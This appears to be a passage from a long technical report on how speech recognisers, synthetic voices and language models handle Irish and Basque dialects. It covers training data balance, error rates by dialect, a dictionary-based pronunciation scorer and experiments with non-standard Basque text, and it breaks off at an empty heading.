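Ulster recordings are the best choice for lowering average error, lowering error on the worst-served dialect, and narrowing the gap between dialects. Munster ranks second on average error and, narrowly, on the worst-served dialect, while Connacht ranks second on the gap. Recording either Munster or Connacht speech would lower the error rate for every dialect but leave a wider gap than recording nothing.

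Munster speakers would choose differently. Their error rate is 23.6 per cent with Munster recordings and 25.8 with Ulster ones, a difference of 22 errors per 1,000 words. Ulster speakers gain more from the opposite choice, which saves them 35 errors per 1,000 words. The choice makes almost no difference to Connacht speakers, whose rate is 28.2 per cent with Munster data, 28.6 with Ulster data and 28.8 with their own. If each dialect had one vote, Munster data would win two to one, but Connacht's vote would depend on a 0.4-point difference. The paper gives only one result for each system, and a difference that small could easily come from chance.

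The average also depends on how many users speak each dialect, and the test set gives the dialects similar weight. If Connacht and Munster speakers are equally numerous, Ulster recordings produce the lower average only when Ulster speakers make up more than about 27 per cent of users. At that share, their gain of 3.5 points balances the losses of 2.2 points in Munster and 0.4 in Connacht. Below 27 per cent, Munster recordings produce the lower average, but a team that cares about the worst-served dialect would still record Ulster.

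Lonergan and colleagues decided to concentrate on Ulster, and suggested that some extra Munster data might be justified afterwards because it would also help Connacht speakers.

### Teaching a recogniser to identify the dialect

Developers can also train a recogniser to identify a speaker's dialect. ABAIR's first dialect identifier, described in Lonergan and colleagues' other 2023 paper, labelled 73 per cent of test recordings correctly, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. It recognised Ulster speech 94 per cent of the time but often confused Connacht with Munster.

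Adding a second program that classified the transcripts raised the accuracy to 76 per cent. The written standard has removed so much dialect from modern text that the team took much of this program's training data from works written between 1900 and 1950, before the standard existed. The program correctly classified 87 per cent of text similar to its training data, but only 54 per cent of the transcripts of the test recordings.

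Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Low-resource speech recognition and dialect identification of Irish in a multi-task framework*, trained one model to recognise Irish speech and identify its dialect. They put a dialect label at the start of each training transcript, so the model had to predict the dialect as well as the words. Dialect accuracy reached 81.5 per cent, but the model made more errors in recognising words. A model trained only to recognise speech had a word error rate of 15.8 per cent, while the same design trained on both tasks had a rate of 18.1 per cent at first and 16.7 per cent in the arrangement the team preferred. An older type of recogniser, with separate components for sounds, pronunciation and word sequences, had a lower rate than any of these, at 13.2 per cent.

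In the larger of the joint models, Connacht had become the worst-served dialect, with an error rate of 17.0 per cent against 15.5 for Ulster and 14.5 for Munster. It is hard to say why. The team gave no dialect breakdown for the model trained only on recognition, so it is unclear whether the dialect labels helped Ulster. The Ulster test material was also different. The team had only 3,000 sentences for Ulster volunteers to read, which made it hard to keep training and test sentences apart, and it added 12 minutes of audiobook to the Ulster test set.

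### Fotheidil and the radio archive

ABAIR's newer dialect-by-dialect results come from Fotheidil, its free web service for transcribing audio and video. Minister Calleary launched the service in December 2025 and announced ABAIR's funding for the next five years, according to the Department of Rural and Community Development and the Gaeltacht's *Minister Calleary approves over €2 million for ABAIR project* (2025).

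In *Fotheidil*, Lonergan, Saratxaga and colleagues (2025) started with 398 hours of transcribed speech: 165 from Connacht, 124 from Munster, 91 from Ulster and 18 from non-native speakers. Ulster was still the scarcest dialect, so the team added untranscribed recordings. They trained a first recogniser, the "teacher", on the 398 hours and used it to transcribe 3,230 hours of programmes from Raidió na Gaeltachta, the Irish-language radio station, including about 1,000 hours of a programme with mainly Ulster speakers. They then trained a second recogniser, the "student", on both collections, masking parts of the sound so that it would cope better with imperfect recordings. They also added a language model to choose between possible transcripts.

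| Word error rate, per cent | Ulster | Connacht | Munster | Non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed speech only | 18.5 | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| With radio recordings | 15.3 | 13.1 | 10.2 | 12.6 |
| With radio and language model | 12.7 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 10.4 |

The radio recordings helped Ulster speakers most. The gap in error rate between Ulster and Munster speakers fell from 7.7 points to 5.1, then to 3.9 with the language model. The system still made about 1.4 times as many errors on Ulster speakers as on Munster speakers. The ratio was 1.3 for the large balanced system in the 2023 experiment, but the test sets differed, so the comparison is rough. The system also made fewer errors on non-native speakers than on native speakers from Ulster or Connacht, although non-native speakers supplied less than 5 per cent of the transcribed training speech. However, the test included only 1.3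 hours of non-native speech.

The language model lowered the error rate by 17 per cent for Ulster speakers, 11 per cent for Connacht speakers and 14 per cent for Munster speakers, even though it was trained mainly on modern written Irish, most of which follows the standard. The test used prompts written or chosen for each dialect, so this is fairly good evidence that the model didn't improve recognition of one dialect at the expense of another. It could still regularly replace a few dialect words without much effect on the overall error rate.

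Users may influence this in future, because the team plans to collect and train on the corrections people make to their transcripts. If enough users changed "toiseacht" to "tosú", the recogniser would learn to make that change itself.

### BlasBench: a public test without dialects

ABAIR's dialect figures come from its own recordings and cover its own systems. *BlasBench* (Raj and Conway, 2026) compares 12 recognisers, including commercial and open ones, on two public collections of people reading Irish aloud, Common Voice and FLEURS. Its software tidies the transcripts before scoring but keeps the accents and the changes to the start of words that carry meaning in Irish. A general-purpose tool might strip the accent from "féar" (grass) and treat it as "fear" (man).

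Microsoft's Azure had the lowest error rate on Common Voice, 22.2 per cent, but 57.5 on FLEURS. The best open model, Meta's Omnilingual ASR, had 30.6 on Common Voice and 39.1 on FLEURS. All four versions of Whisper exceeded 100 per cent on both, often because they wrote fluent English unrelated to the recording. A later open recogniser, jyoutir's *blas-m3-lm*, lowered the Common Voice rate to 19.95 per cent and had 48.05 on FLEURS.

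None of these figures shows how well the systems recognise each dialect. Raj and Conway state that neither collection has dialect labels or covers the three dialects equally. However, the datasheet for the same release, Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), does list speakers' self-declared varieties, with Connacht given for 25.9 per cent of clips, Munster for 20.6 and Ulster for 10.2. Only four of the 278 speakers chose standard Irish. A rough breakdown by dialect might be possible if the test portion contains enough labelled clips, but many contributors are learners, and a learner who prefers Ulster Irish may not sound like someone from Donegal.

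Researchers also disagree about whether the Irish speakers in FLEURS are native. Raj and Conway describe them as native, whereas the Fotheidil team judged them mostly non-native and thought the sentences looked like machine translations from English. If the Fotheidil team is right, a good score on FLEURS is weak evidence that a system works in the Gaeltacht.

The hardest sentences give some indirect evidence about dialect. Raj and Conway looked at those on which every system except Whisper got more than half the words wrong. In Common Voice these were short, and many contained dialect words such as "chuile" ("every"), Gaeltacht place names or idioms. The researchers attribute the errors to training data in which such forms are rare. Length also accounts for some of the difficulty, because a few errors in a sentence of four to six words are enough to push the error rate past 50 per cent.

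Better tests are in preparation. ABAIR's January 2026 notes (Ní Chiaráin, Ní Chasaide and colleagues, *Planning Meeting*) list new test sets with a wider range of accents, taken partly from local radio, and a comparison with commercial systems. Researchers at Ulster University plan to record children from all three dialect areas and to sort Whisper's mistakes by cause, with a separate category for dialect verb forms.

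## Irish synthetic voices and the dialect they speak

A recogniser can accept all three pronunciations of "dúnfaidh" and write the same word each time, but a synthetic voice has to use one of them. ABAIR chooses speakers from particular places and builds voices that keep their dialects. By contrast, the voice Lane released in October 2026 does not imitate any particular speaker. It was made by adapting a general speech model with 12.8 hours of recordings that 202 volunteers had contributed online.

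### ABAIR's voices

ABAIR never planned a single national voice. In *The language communities as active partners in technology provisions*, Ní Chasaide, Ní Chiaráin and colleagues (2023) argue that because Irish has no spoken standard, it would be unacceptable to impose one dialect on speakers of the others. They expect that people in Connemara, in Connacht, would be reluctant to use a Donegal voice and might have trouble understanding it. They also consider a non-native voice inappropriate for Gaeltacht communities.

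The team therefore divided its software into parts that all dialects share and parts specific to each dialect, such as the rules that turn spelling into sounds. It started with Donegal, in Ulster, then adapted the rules for Connacht and Munster. It also wrote separate scripts for the speakers to read, using material in their own dialects. By 2023 the ABAIR website offered one Ulster voice, two Connacht voices and three Munster voices.

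These voices share one model. Murphy, Lonergan and colleagues (2023) explain in *ABAIR & ÉIST* that good recordings were scarce, so the team pooled about 40 hours from all the dialects and labelled each transcript with the dialect and the speaker. The dialect label selects the right pronunciation rules, and the speaker label lets the model learn what is particular to each speaker. In principle, a Munster voice can benefit from Ulster recordings without picking up Ulster pronunciations.

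People who needed the voices influenced what the ABAIR team built. Parents of visually impaired children contacted ABAIR before it had released any voice, because the children were struggling to stay in Irish-medium schools. A blind programmer later joined the team, helped design a screen reader and tested it with pupils. The parent of non-speaking autistic children, who is now a doctoral researcher on the project, asked for a device that would speak Irish for them so that they could remain at their school and talk to relatives in the Gaeltacht. The choice of dialect matters a great deal for a child who talks through such a device, because the child has no other accent.

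ABAIR takes new voices to Oireachtas na Samhna, a yearly Irish-language festival, where it also records speakers. ABAIR's *Introduction to the new female Connaught text-to-speech voice* (2022) invited the public to hear a voice called Sibéal there and comment on it. The team regards each voice as a "virtual native-speaker" that can help a community keep its dialect. One of the Kerry voices reproduces the speech of a well-known local man who had died, and ABAIR built it with his family's support.

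### A month of recording in An Rinn

The team first recorded speakers it could find in Dublin. This proved too limiting, so it began recording in the Gaeltacht, sometimes in people's homes. Nic Corcráin (2025), in *2025-08 Recordings Report*, describes one such project in An Rinn, a small Gaeltacht on the Waterford coast where people speak a Munster dialect.

The speaker, Fianait Nic Mhurchú, grew up in An Rinn, went to school through Irish and works in Irish-medium education. In July 2025 she recorded 11 sessions in her living room, with soundboards around the microphone and a duvet on top. Farm machinery on the road sometimes interrupted the work, and a power cut switched off the equipment. The sessions lasted 16.5 hours in total and produced 11 hours of usable speech.

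Most of the texts came from the area, including stories from a local journal, so the recordings have local words as well as a local accent. Nic Mhurchú used "dhein" where the standard has "rinne" ("did"), and "cathú orm" where many learners would say "brón orm" ("I'm sorry"). A script in standard Irish would have produced standard words in a Waterford accent. Some Ulster texts got into the script by mistake, and Nic Corcráin recommended removing them before training. In December 2025 the government launched a Waterford voice alongside a male voice from Gaoth Dobhair in Donegal.

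### Turning a dictionary into a scorer

Lane had no access to recordings like these, because ABAIR's are not public. Learners made many of the recordings in Common Voice, the largest open collection of Irish speech. But dictionaries document Irish pronunciation well, and Lane used one to partly make up for the shortage.

Lane started with Qwen3-TTS, a speech model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was trained on ten languages, none of them Irish. Lane fine-tuned it on 12,311 Common Voice clips and labelled all 202 volunteers as one speaker, so that the model would produce an average voice rather than copy an identifiable person. A blend of three volunteers failed a test of this because it was too close to one of them, but the average of all 202 passed.

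To build the scorer, Lane took 11,532 Irish words, with their pronunciations and dialect labels, from Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers. The dialects differ on 4,354 of these words, which make up about a third of the words in ordinary sentences.

Lane then replaced the words in the training transcripts with the dictionary's sounds, leaving out the roughly 15 per cent of words that the dictionary lacked. Nobody listened to the recordings to check that the volunteers had made these sounds. Next, Lane fine-tuned XLS-R, the multilingual model that ABAIR had used to compare training sets, to predict the sounds from the audio. For speakers who weren't in the training data, 16 per cent of its predictions didn't match the dictionary.

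To score a new clip, the program predicts its sounds and compares them with the dictionary's pronunciation of the same sentence. This gives a phone error rate, which is calculated like the word error rate but counts single sounds. Suppose the dictionary gives "tá" ("is") as a "t" followed by a long "a". Nic Mhurchú says "thá", which begins with an "h", so one of the two sounds would count as wrong and the word's error rate would be 0.5.

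A speech recogniser can also be used to test a synthetic voice, but it makes different mistakes. In one clip the voice pronounced "níl dada cearr leis" ("there's nothing wrong with him") almost exactly as the dictionary gives it, yet the recogniser transcribed "cearr" ("wrong") as "ceithre" ("four"). In another, the recogniser got nearly every word right even though the voice gave several vowels the wrong length or quality.

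### Training on the best samples

Lane had the model read 250 sentences four times each, with enough randomness to make the readings differ, and gave each of the 1,000 clips a score:

score = −E + 0.5 × (D − E)

E is the clip's phone error rate against the target reference, and D is its lowest error rate against the references for the other dialects. A penalty ruled out clips that a recogniser couldn't transcribe. Lane kept the best clip for each sentence if D − E was at least −0.05. Only 84 clips remained, and Lane trained the voice further on those.

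The released voice was meant to match a general reference that didn't belong to any one dialect, and the formula used to select its clips removes the most dialectal samples. Suppose a sentence has 40 sounds and a clip differs from the general reference in four of them, so E is 0.10. If the clip differs from the closest dialect reference in six sounds, D is 0.15, the score D − E is 0.05, and the clip can be chosen. If the clip is nearly perfect Ulster Irish and differs from the Ulster reference in only one sound, D is 0.025 and the score is −0.075, which is below the limit, so Lane's procedure discards the clip.

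Lane measured intelligibility by the character error rate, which counts wrong letters in a recogniser's transcript of the synthetic speech. On sentences from FLEURS, the extra training lowered the rate from 0.225 to 0.159. Recordings of people reading the sentences had a rate of 0.096, because the recogniser makes mistakes on human speech too. The extra training therefore closed about half of the gap between synthetic and human speech. A second round made no significant difference.

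The dictionary accounted for only part of this gain. On the same sentences, training on 84 randomly chosen clips lowered the rate from 0.222 to 0.197, and training on the dictionary scorer's choices lowered it to 0.153. Choosing clips by how well a recogniser transcribed them lowered it further, to 0.133, but that method optimises the same kind of measure that the test uses. When Lane tested both voices with an independent recogniser, they were equally good. The dictionary scorer's main advantage is that it can also measure dialect.

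### Why the voice stayed in Munster

The scorer assigns each clip to the dialect whose reference it is closest to. Before extra training on the best samples, 86 per cent of the voice's test sentences were closest to Munster and 5 per cent to Ulster. Afterwards the Munster share was 89 per cent, so selection slightly strengthened the majority form.

Lane tried three ways to steer the voice towards Ulster, and all of them failed. Training on the best samples didn't reduce the Munster share. Lane also trained the model on pairs of its own clips, with one clip in each pair marked as better. But only 25 of the 1,000 samples had Ulster-leaning sounds, so the clips in a pair differed mainly in clarity. Finally, training on the real recordings that the scorer had identified as Ulster made the voice worse without changing its accent.

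Lane blames the training data. Of the 12,311 clips, the scorer classed 8,451 as leaning towards Munster, 593 towards Connacht and 229 towards Ulster. At the average clip length, the Ulster clips total about 14 minutes. Lane concludes that the next investment should go towards recording dialect speakers with their consent, since a better algorithm can't supply the missing speech.

| | Ulster | Connacht | Munster |
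|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of speech recorded for ABAIR's voices | 22.2 | 8.8 | 10.4 |
| Dictionary pronunciations in Lane's scorer | 9,253 | 5,473 | 6,545 |
| Common Voice clips, as Lane's scorer classed them | 229 | 593 | 8,451 |
| Common Voice clips, as speakers labelled themselves | 1,567 | 3,978 | 3,157 |

Ulster has the most pronunciations in the dictionary and the most recordings in ABAIR's voice collection, but the fewest clips in Common Voice. A developer who checked only the dictionary would therefore overestimate how well open recordings cover Ulster.

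The last two rows differ sharply. Connacht clips outnumber Munster ones in the speakers' own labels, which come from Mozilla's datasheet for a slightly earlier release of Common Voice, but Munster clips outnumber Connacht ones by 14 to 1 in the scorer's labels. Learners may choose the label of a dialect they admire but don't sound like, which would explain some of the difference. The scorer may also be wrong, for example if learners' Irish is closer to the Munster reference than to the others. Lane hasn't compared the scorer with human judgements. Training on clips from speakers who chose the Ulster label would help show whether the real shortage is as severe as the figure of 229 clips implies.

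### Scoring native speakers against one pronunciation

Lane tested the scorer on recordings of Gaeltacht speakers, using a single reference pronunciation for each word. These speakers had a phone error rate of 0.61, compared with 0.23 for speakers without a label. The rate is a poor measure of how well someone speaks Irish, because it would place people who grew up with the language far below volunteers who include many learners.

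The rate measures how closely a speaker matches the pronunciation that the developer put in the reference. Lane reaches the same conclusion and rejects the rate as a test of native speech. A Gaeltacht speaker who pronounces a word as their neighbours do loses marks wherever the reference has another form, while a learner who has studied the reference form gains marks even if no community speaks that way.

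It is unclear which reference produced these figures. In the main text, Lane describes it as leaning towards the standard, which would put native speakers of every dialect at a disadvantage. An appendix instead attributes the figures to a reference for a single dialect. If so, speakers of that dialect should have done fairly well, and the rates for everyone else would be much higher than the average of 0.61.

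Dialect differences probably don't account for all of the 0.61. Only about a third of the words in ordinary sentences differ between dialects, and usually only some of the sounds in those words differ. Unless the dictionary misses many differences, even someone who used another dialect's form every time should get fewer than a third of the sounds wrong. The scorer may also have failed to recognise many native sounds. It was trained on recordings that included many learners, with labels taken from the dictionary whatever the volunteer had said. If learners often replace an Irish consonant with an English one, the scorer will learn to treat the English sound as correct and may score the Irish one wrongly.

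Lane recommends matching the reference to the speaker's dialect. An Ulster speaker who ended "dúnfaidh" in "hee" would then get full marks, and so would a Munster speaker who ended it in "hig". If a team didn't know the speaker's dialect, it could score the clip against the references for all three dialects and keep the lowest error rate. It would need to score whole sentences this way, because a voice that changed dialect from word to word could get a perfect score if each word were scored separately.

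Three references still wouldn't cover every community, and "thá" might count as a mistake against a reference based on Kerry Irish. Matching also wouldn't help where the scorer can't recognise the sounds. To recognise them, it would need native recordings in its training data, which Common Voice lacks.

### The missing listeners

Nobody has yet tested Lane's voice on native listeners, and all the results so far come from software. Lane has designed a study with 29 test items, some of them dialect-sensitive, but still has to recruit people for it. Lane does not claim that the voice sounds natural or authentic.

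A speech recogniser's results depend heavily on its training data. Raj and Conway found that recognisers fine-tuned on Common Voice had word error rates 33 to 43 points higher on FLEURS. The main recogniser Lane used to evaluate the voice had trained on recordings that overlap with the voice's own training data. An independent recogniser confirmed the improvement, with the character error rate falling from 0.218 to 0.175, but both recognisers could share a bias towards accents that are common in open data.

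ABAIR has tested its voices on people, but it hasn't tested whether someone from Donegal would accept the Donegal voice as local. Ní Chasaide, Ní Chiaráin and colleagues report in *Leveraging Phonetic and Speech Research for Irish Language Revitalisation and Maintenance* that 73 per cent of 288 students agreed that the voices were clear enough to understand, and that ratings for naturalness were similar. The students were rating older voices in a chatbot for schools.

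The January 2026 planning notes by Ní Chiaráin and colleagues include a list of errors in each voice and new testing standards, mainly for intelligibility. The team also wants to use speech recognition in the evaluation, but Lonergan and colleagues found that recognisers favoured Munster speech even with balanced training data, so an Ulster voice could get a worse score than an equally good Munster one. Listeners from each Gaeltacht could settle whether such a score is fair by saying where they think the speaker comes from and whether they would use the voice.

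### Should learners' recordings train a voice?

ABAIR uses learners' recordings for recognition but not for synthesis. According to the Fotheidil paper by Lonergan and colleagues, none of the 41.4 hours recorded for the voices came from non-native speakers. Ní Chasaide and colleagues consider learners' speech essential for recognition because many of the planned applications are for learners. In *Humans Only; AI Need Not Apply*, Thomas (2025) likewise wants language apps to recognise learners' speech but use native speakers' voices, and cites Duolingo's Irish voices as failing to meet users' needs.

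The division makes sense because a recogniser maps many pronunciations to one spelling, so it can learn how learners say a word and still recognise a native speaker's pronunciation. A synthetic voice produces only one pronunciation of a word at a time. Every recording in its training data influences that pronunciation, so if most of the speakers are learners, the voice will tend to pronounce words as they do.

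Some learners on an Irish-language forum disagreed about speech recognition. galaxyrocker (2024) argued that a recogniser trained on native speech would be useful because it would fail on poor pronunciation, which might make learners realise that their accent was the problem. Another member, Ade, replied that such learners would probably stop using it. galaxyrocker also worried that non-native recordings would vastly outnumber native ones, and that people would wrongly describe themselves as native speakers.

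The first worry isn't supported in ABAIR's case, because non-native speech makes up less than 5 per cent of its transcribed training data, but it is a fair description of the risk with Common Voice. ABAIR's published comparisons removed one dialect at a time and never the learners, so they don't show whether learners' recordings make a recogniser worse for native speakers. Lonergan and colleagues asked contributors about their language background and used only native speakers for the 2024 tests, but this relies on people describing themselves honestly and accurately.

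galaxyrocker's argument is stronger for software that teaches pronunciation than for software that transcribes. A dictation program should understand everyone, whereas a teaching program has to notice mistakes, and a system trained on learners may have learned to accept them. Lane's result shows the opposite danger. If a school used that scorer with a single reference, a child from the Gaeltacht could get lower marks than a learner from Dublin. A pronunciation tutor therefore needs native recordings from each dialect even more than a dictation program does.

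Ní Chasaide and colleagues also object to companies that build Irish voices from learners' speech. They fear that learners will copy these voices, and that using them in the Gaeltacht would lower the status of native dialects. They cite Dorian's research on language loss in support, but they haven't measured these effects for synthetic voices.

Developers outside ABAIR have little choice of data, though, and a voice trained partly on learners may be the only one they can legally build and share. More native recordings in the open collection would give them more choice. Údarás na Gaeltachta, the state agency for the Gaeltacht, has asked Irish speakers to record for Common Voice, which lets contributors tag their dialect. The agency's *Irish voices needed* reports that ABAIR sees the campaign as complementing its own work. Ulster speakers would have to contribute more than 10,000 clips of average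 length to match the 11 hours from An Rinn.

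## Basque models trained on the standard language

Unlike Irish, Basque has a standard that people speak as well as write. About a million people speak Basque, a language with no known relatives, in a region on both sides of the western end of the border between Spain and France. The standard, Euskara Batua ("unified Basque"), is less than 60 years old, but schools and broadcasters use it, and nearly all new writing in Basque follows it. A model trained on modern Basque text is therefore trained almost entirely on Batua.

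### The making of Batua

Basque varies a great deal over a small area. In 1869 Louis-Lucien Bonaparte counted eight dialects and 25 subdialects, and the linguist Koldo Zuazo now distinguishes five. People speak Western Basque in Biscay and the west of Gipuzkoa, Central Basque in most of Gipuzkoa, and Navarrese in Navarre. Speakers of Navarrese-Lapurdian and Zuberoan live mainly in France.

Euskaltzaindia, the academy of the Basque language, set out to unify the written language when it began work in 1918, but it had achieved almost nothing by the 1960s. By then Franco's dictatorship had suppressed the public use of Basque for a generation. *La estandarización del euskera* (Zabaleta, 2019) describes the starting point as political repression and radical diglossia, the use of one language for formal matters and another at home.

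In 1968 the academy held a congress at Arantzazu, where the linguist Koldo Mitxelena proposed a standard based on the Central dialects. According to *A Catalog of Basque Dialectal Resources* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2026), Central Basque was chosen because it had the most literary prestige and speakers of every dialect could understand it. The congress amended the proposal and accepted it. Its guidelines covered spelling, vocabulary and noun endings, and a standard set of verb forms followed in 1973. This account of the congress relies on Garabide's *Language standardisation* (2010), which collects testimony from people who helped to make the standard, so it probably reflects their view of events.

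Haugen thought that people adopt a norm only if they gain something by it, and Basque speakers gained from adopting Batua. From 1979 the Basque provinces of Spain had their own government, and Batua became the language of its schools, broadcasters and offices. Speakers from distant areas could now understand each other, and they no longer had to switch to Spanish or French to discuss their work. Adults who wanted to learn Basque had one form to study. The academy's research found that Basque was growing most where schools taught Batua rather than a local dialect. The standard doesn't account for all of that growth, since schooling in any form of Basque would have added speakers.

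Batua is hard to follow for people who speak the westernmost and easternmost dialects, and critics nicknamed it "Euskeranto", after the invented language Esperanto. Most speakers don't pronounce the letter "h", but Batua requires them to write it, so they had to memorize which words contain it. Some purists feared that the standard would kill the dialects. Its makers meant it for writing and for conversation between regions, but the linguist William Haddican observed that dialect speakers often come to see it as more correct than their own speech. Zuazo, who speaks Western Basque and defends the dialects, still considers it fair that Batua was based on the Central dialects.

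Western Basque later got its own written standard. In 2001 the Labayru institute published a guide to its spelling, word forms and syntax. A radio station, Bizkaia Irratia, and a news site, Bizkaie!, now use it, as does the Biscayan parliament in some of its minutes. Labayru also has an online dictionary and grammar. Standard Western Basque lets people use the dialect for news and law, but it also favors some Western forms over others, as Batua did for the whole language.

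The general dictionaries are more restrictive. The academy's online dictionary labels words by dialect, but according to Bengoetxea and colleagues, such dictionaries include only dialect words that the standard accepts. They list "berba", a Western term for "word", but not its local variants "berbie" and "berbi". A developer who checked text against such a dictionary would treat these variants as spelling mistakes.

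### What the Latxa corpus contains

HiTZ, the language technology centre at the University of the Basque Country, compiled the largest collection of standard Basque text, 1.22 billion words, for its Latxa language models. Latxa models start from Meta's Llama, which was already trained on English and other languages, and continue training on this Basque text. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares several ways of then training them to follow instructions. The version trained on both English and Basque instructions averaged 73.1 per cent on nine English tests, against 69.8 for the English base model, so learning Basque did not lower its English scores.

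*BERnaT* measures how much non-standard language the corpus contains. Its team labelled each sentence as standard or non-standard with a classifier from an earlier study of young Basque speakers on Twitter. They calculated the non-standard share of every document and averaged it within each source. They did the same for two collections they had added, one of social media posts and one of texts by classical writers from the 16th century to 1975.

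| Source | Words (millions) | Non-standard share of an average document |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 51 | 0.001 |
| *Egunkaria*, a newspaper | 39 | 0.003 |
| EusCrawl, selected websites | 359 | 0.004 |
| Colossal OSCAR, web pages | 105 | 0.018 |
| CulturaX, web pages | 541 | 0.019 |
| HPLT, web pages | 120 | 0.030 |
| Booktegi, books | 3 | 0.073 |
| Social media posts (added) | 188 | 0.14 |
| Classical writers (added) | 21 | 0.73 |

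The average for the Latxa corpus, weighted by the number of documents in each source, is about 0.011, or roughly one sentence in 90. The web collections have somewhat higher shares than Wikipedia and the newspaper. The team thinks two of these collections score lower than HPLT because they were cleaned more heavily.

These figures are a rough guide to dialect. The classifier doesn't identify which dialect a sentence is in, and "non-standard" also covers slang, creative spelling and posts that mix Basque with Spanish. Classical writers score high partly because they wrote before the standard spelling existed.

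### Do models understand the dialects?

Bengoetxea's *Language Variability in Basque* gives an example from July 2024. A user asked Anthropic's Claude "How are you?" in a Central Basque dialect, and it replied in German that it didn't understand. It identified the language only after the user asked whether it spoke Basque.

Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2025), in *Lost in Variation?*, tested this more systematically with natural language inference, a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, if the first says that a town has offered cures for centuries, a second saying that the town is fifty years old contradicts it. Guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time.

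The researchers asked 12 native speakers to rewrite sentences from 621 standard Basque pairs as they would say them. One standard sentence ends "ezusteko agur honekin" ("with this unexpected farewell"). In dialect it became "ezusteko agur horregaz", with the Western ending "-gaz" for "with". This produced 894 dialect pairs, about 590 of them Central, 240 Western and 63 Navarrese. All 12 speakers worked in language technology, so they may write dialect differently from other people.

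XLM-RoBERTa, the best of the models the researchers fine-tuned for the task, got 75.6 per cent of the standard pairs right and 73.2 per cent of the dialect pairs. Some sentences appeared several times in the dialect set. When the researchers removed the repeats, so that both sets had the same 621 items, the dialect score was 71.8 per cent. They report the difference between the standard and dialect scores as highly significant (p < 0.001), but a chi-square test on the two scores gives a p-value of about 0.12, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. Comparing the answers item by item could provide stronger evidence, but that would require the individual answers.

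The drop is clearer for general-purpose language models. Google's Gemma 2 fell from 68.3 to 60.4 per cent on the matched items, and the same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.004. Llama 3.1 fell from 60.7 to 50.1 per cent on the full dialect set. The researchers also ran the test in Spanish, with speakers from Cuba, Ecuador, Uruguay, Andalusia and Tenerife. Most drops there were smaller, and some speakers found it hard to add any dialect features.

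According to the study, Western Basque is the hardest dialect for the fine-tuned models because it is the furthest from the standard. This finding is less secure than the overall drop. Two models, each trained in three ways, gave six comparisons between Western and Central sentences. The Western score was 0.7 to 8.8 points lower in five and 4.1 points higher in the sixth. The Western pairs also come from only about 80 rewritten sentences, each used with three different second sentences. Few of the 80 were the same as the Central ones, so some of the gap could exist because the Western speakers got harder sentences. When the researchers removed repeated sentences from one dialect at a time, accuracy was less than half a point higher without the Western repeats than without the Central ones, and neither removal raised accuracy above that of the full set.

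The 2026 catalogue by Bengoetxea and colleagues allows a fair comparison because it has the same sentences in every dialect. Three translators, one each for Western, Central and Navarrese-Lapurdian, rewrote a test set of about 5,000 pairs. Turning a standard sentence into its dialect version took an average of 15.6 single-letter changes for Western, 24.7 for Central and 29.4 for Navarrese-Lapurdian. In the 2025 data, by contrast, Western was further from the standard than Central.

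The order changed because the Central translator often rearranged the words, which is easy in Basque, while the Western translator mostly kept the original word order. With only one translator for each dialect, the data can't separate the features of a dialect from one person's habits. The count of letter changes is therefore a poor measure of how dialectal a sentence is, as the researchers acknowledge.

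### Adding non-standard text

If models do worse on dialect because they were trained on so little of it, training them on more should help. *BERnaT* tested this in December 2025 by training models from scratch on the standard Latxa corpus, on the "diverse" collection of social media and classical writing, and on both together. It trained models with 51, 124 and 355 million parameters on each of these three datasets. The models can label text but not write it, so the experiment tests only understanding.

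The team also built a tokeniser for each set. The one trained on standard text used 1.29 tokens per word for standard text and 1.62 for diverse text. A tokeniser trained on both used 1.30 and 1.45. Including the diverse text therefore added one token per hundred words of standard Basque and removed 17 per hundred words of diverse Basque.

The team then fine-tuned every model for 15 tasks. Nine used texts in standard Basque, such as news articles. The other six used diverse Basque: four tasks on social media posts, the dialect inference test, and a grammar-labelling task on texts from the 15th to the 18th century. Average scores, out of 100, were as follows.

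| Model size and tasks | Trained on standard text | Trained on diverse text | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million, standard tasks | 74.1 | 71.7 | 73.6 |
| 51 million, diverse tasks | 70.3 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
| 124 million, standard tasks | 75.3 | 72.4 | 75.4 |
| 124 million, diverse tasks | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.3 |
| 355 million, standard tasks | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.9 |
| 355 million, diverse tasks | 73.1 | 71.9 | 73.8 |

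The team concludes that diverse text doesn't harm performance on standard tasks and, in the largest model, improves it. That improvement depends on a single task, coreference, which involves deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The largest model scored 69.7 on it after training on both standard and diverse text, and 58.0 after training on standard text alone. The coreference scores are also erratic, with the standard-only models falling from 64.5 to 58.0 as they got bigger. Without this task, the standard-only model has the higher average at every size, by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3 points.

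Adding diverse text slightly lowers scores on standard tasks. The drop is largest for inference in standard Basque, at 0.8 points in the smallest model, 3.3 in the middle one and 2.1 in the largest. Training on the diverse text also often became unstable, so the team had to make smaller adjustments at each step. To keep the comparison fair, it trained the standard-only models the same way, which may have kept them from reaching their best scores.

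The gains on diverse tasks are modest too. In the largest model, training on both sets raised scores on the four social media tasks and the historical texts by an average of 1.0 point. The benefit was greatest for tasks with few labelled examples, as is usual in a minority language. Even so, standardising the text helped more than training on diverse text did. On the historical task, the largest combined model scored 76.3 with the original wording and 79.7 with the spelling normalised.

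The largest combined model did worse than the standard-only model on only one diverse task, dialect inference. The standard-only model led in all three dialects, 75.5 to 75.1 for Central, 72.5 to 72.1 for Western and 69.8 to 66.7 for Navarrese. These gaps amount to one or two answers per dialect, so the models were effectively tied. The diverse-only model scored much lower, with 58.8 for Western, but it did almost as badly on the standard version of the test, so dialect wasn't the cause.

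The team attributes this to fine-tuning, which used 392,000 examples that software had translated from English into standard Basque. With that much standard text in the last stage, the earlier training text matters less. The added text may also have been the wrong kind. Most of it came from social media, where the classifier labelled only 14 per cent of an average user's sentences as non-standard, and the classical writers were too few and too old to represent how people in Biscay write today. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a large collection of modern dialect writing would help.

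### When a model writes the dialect

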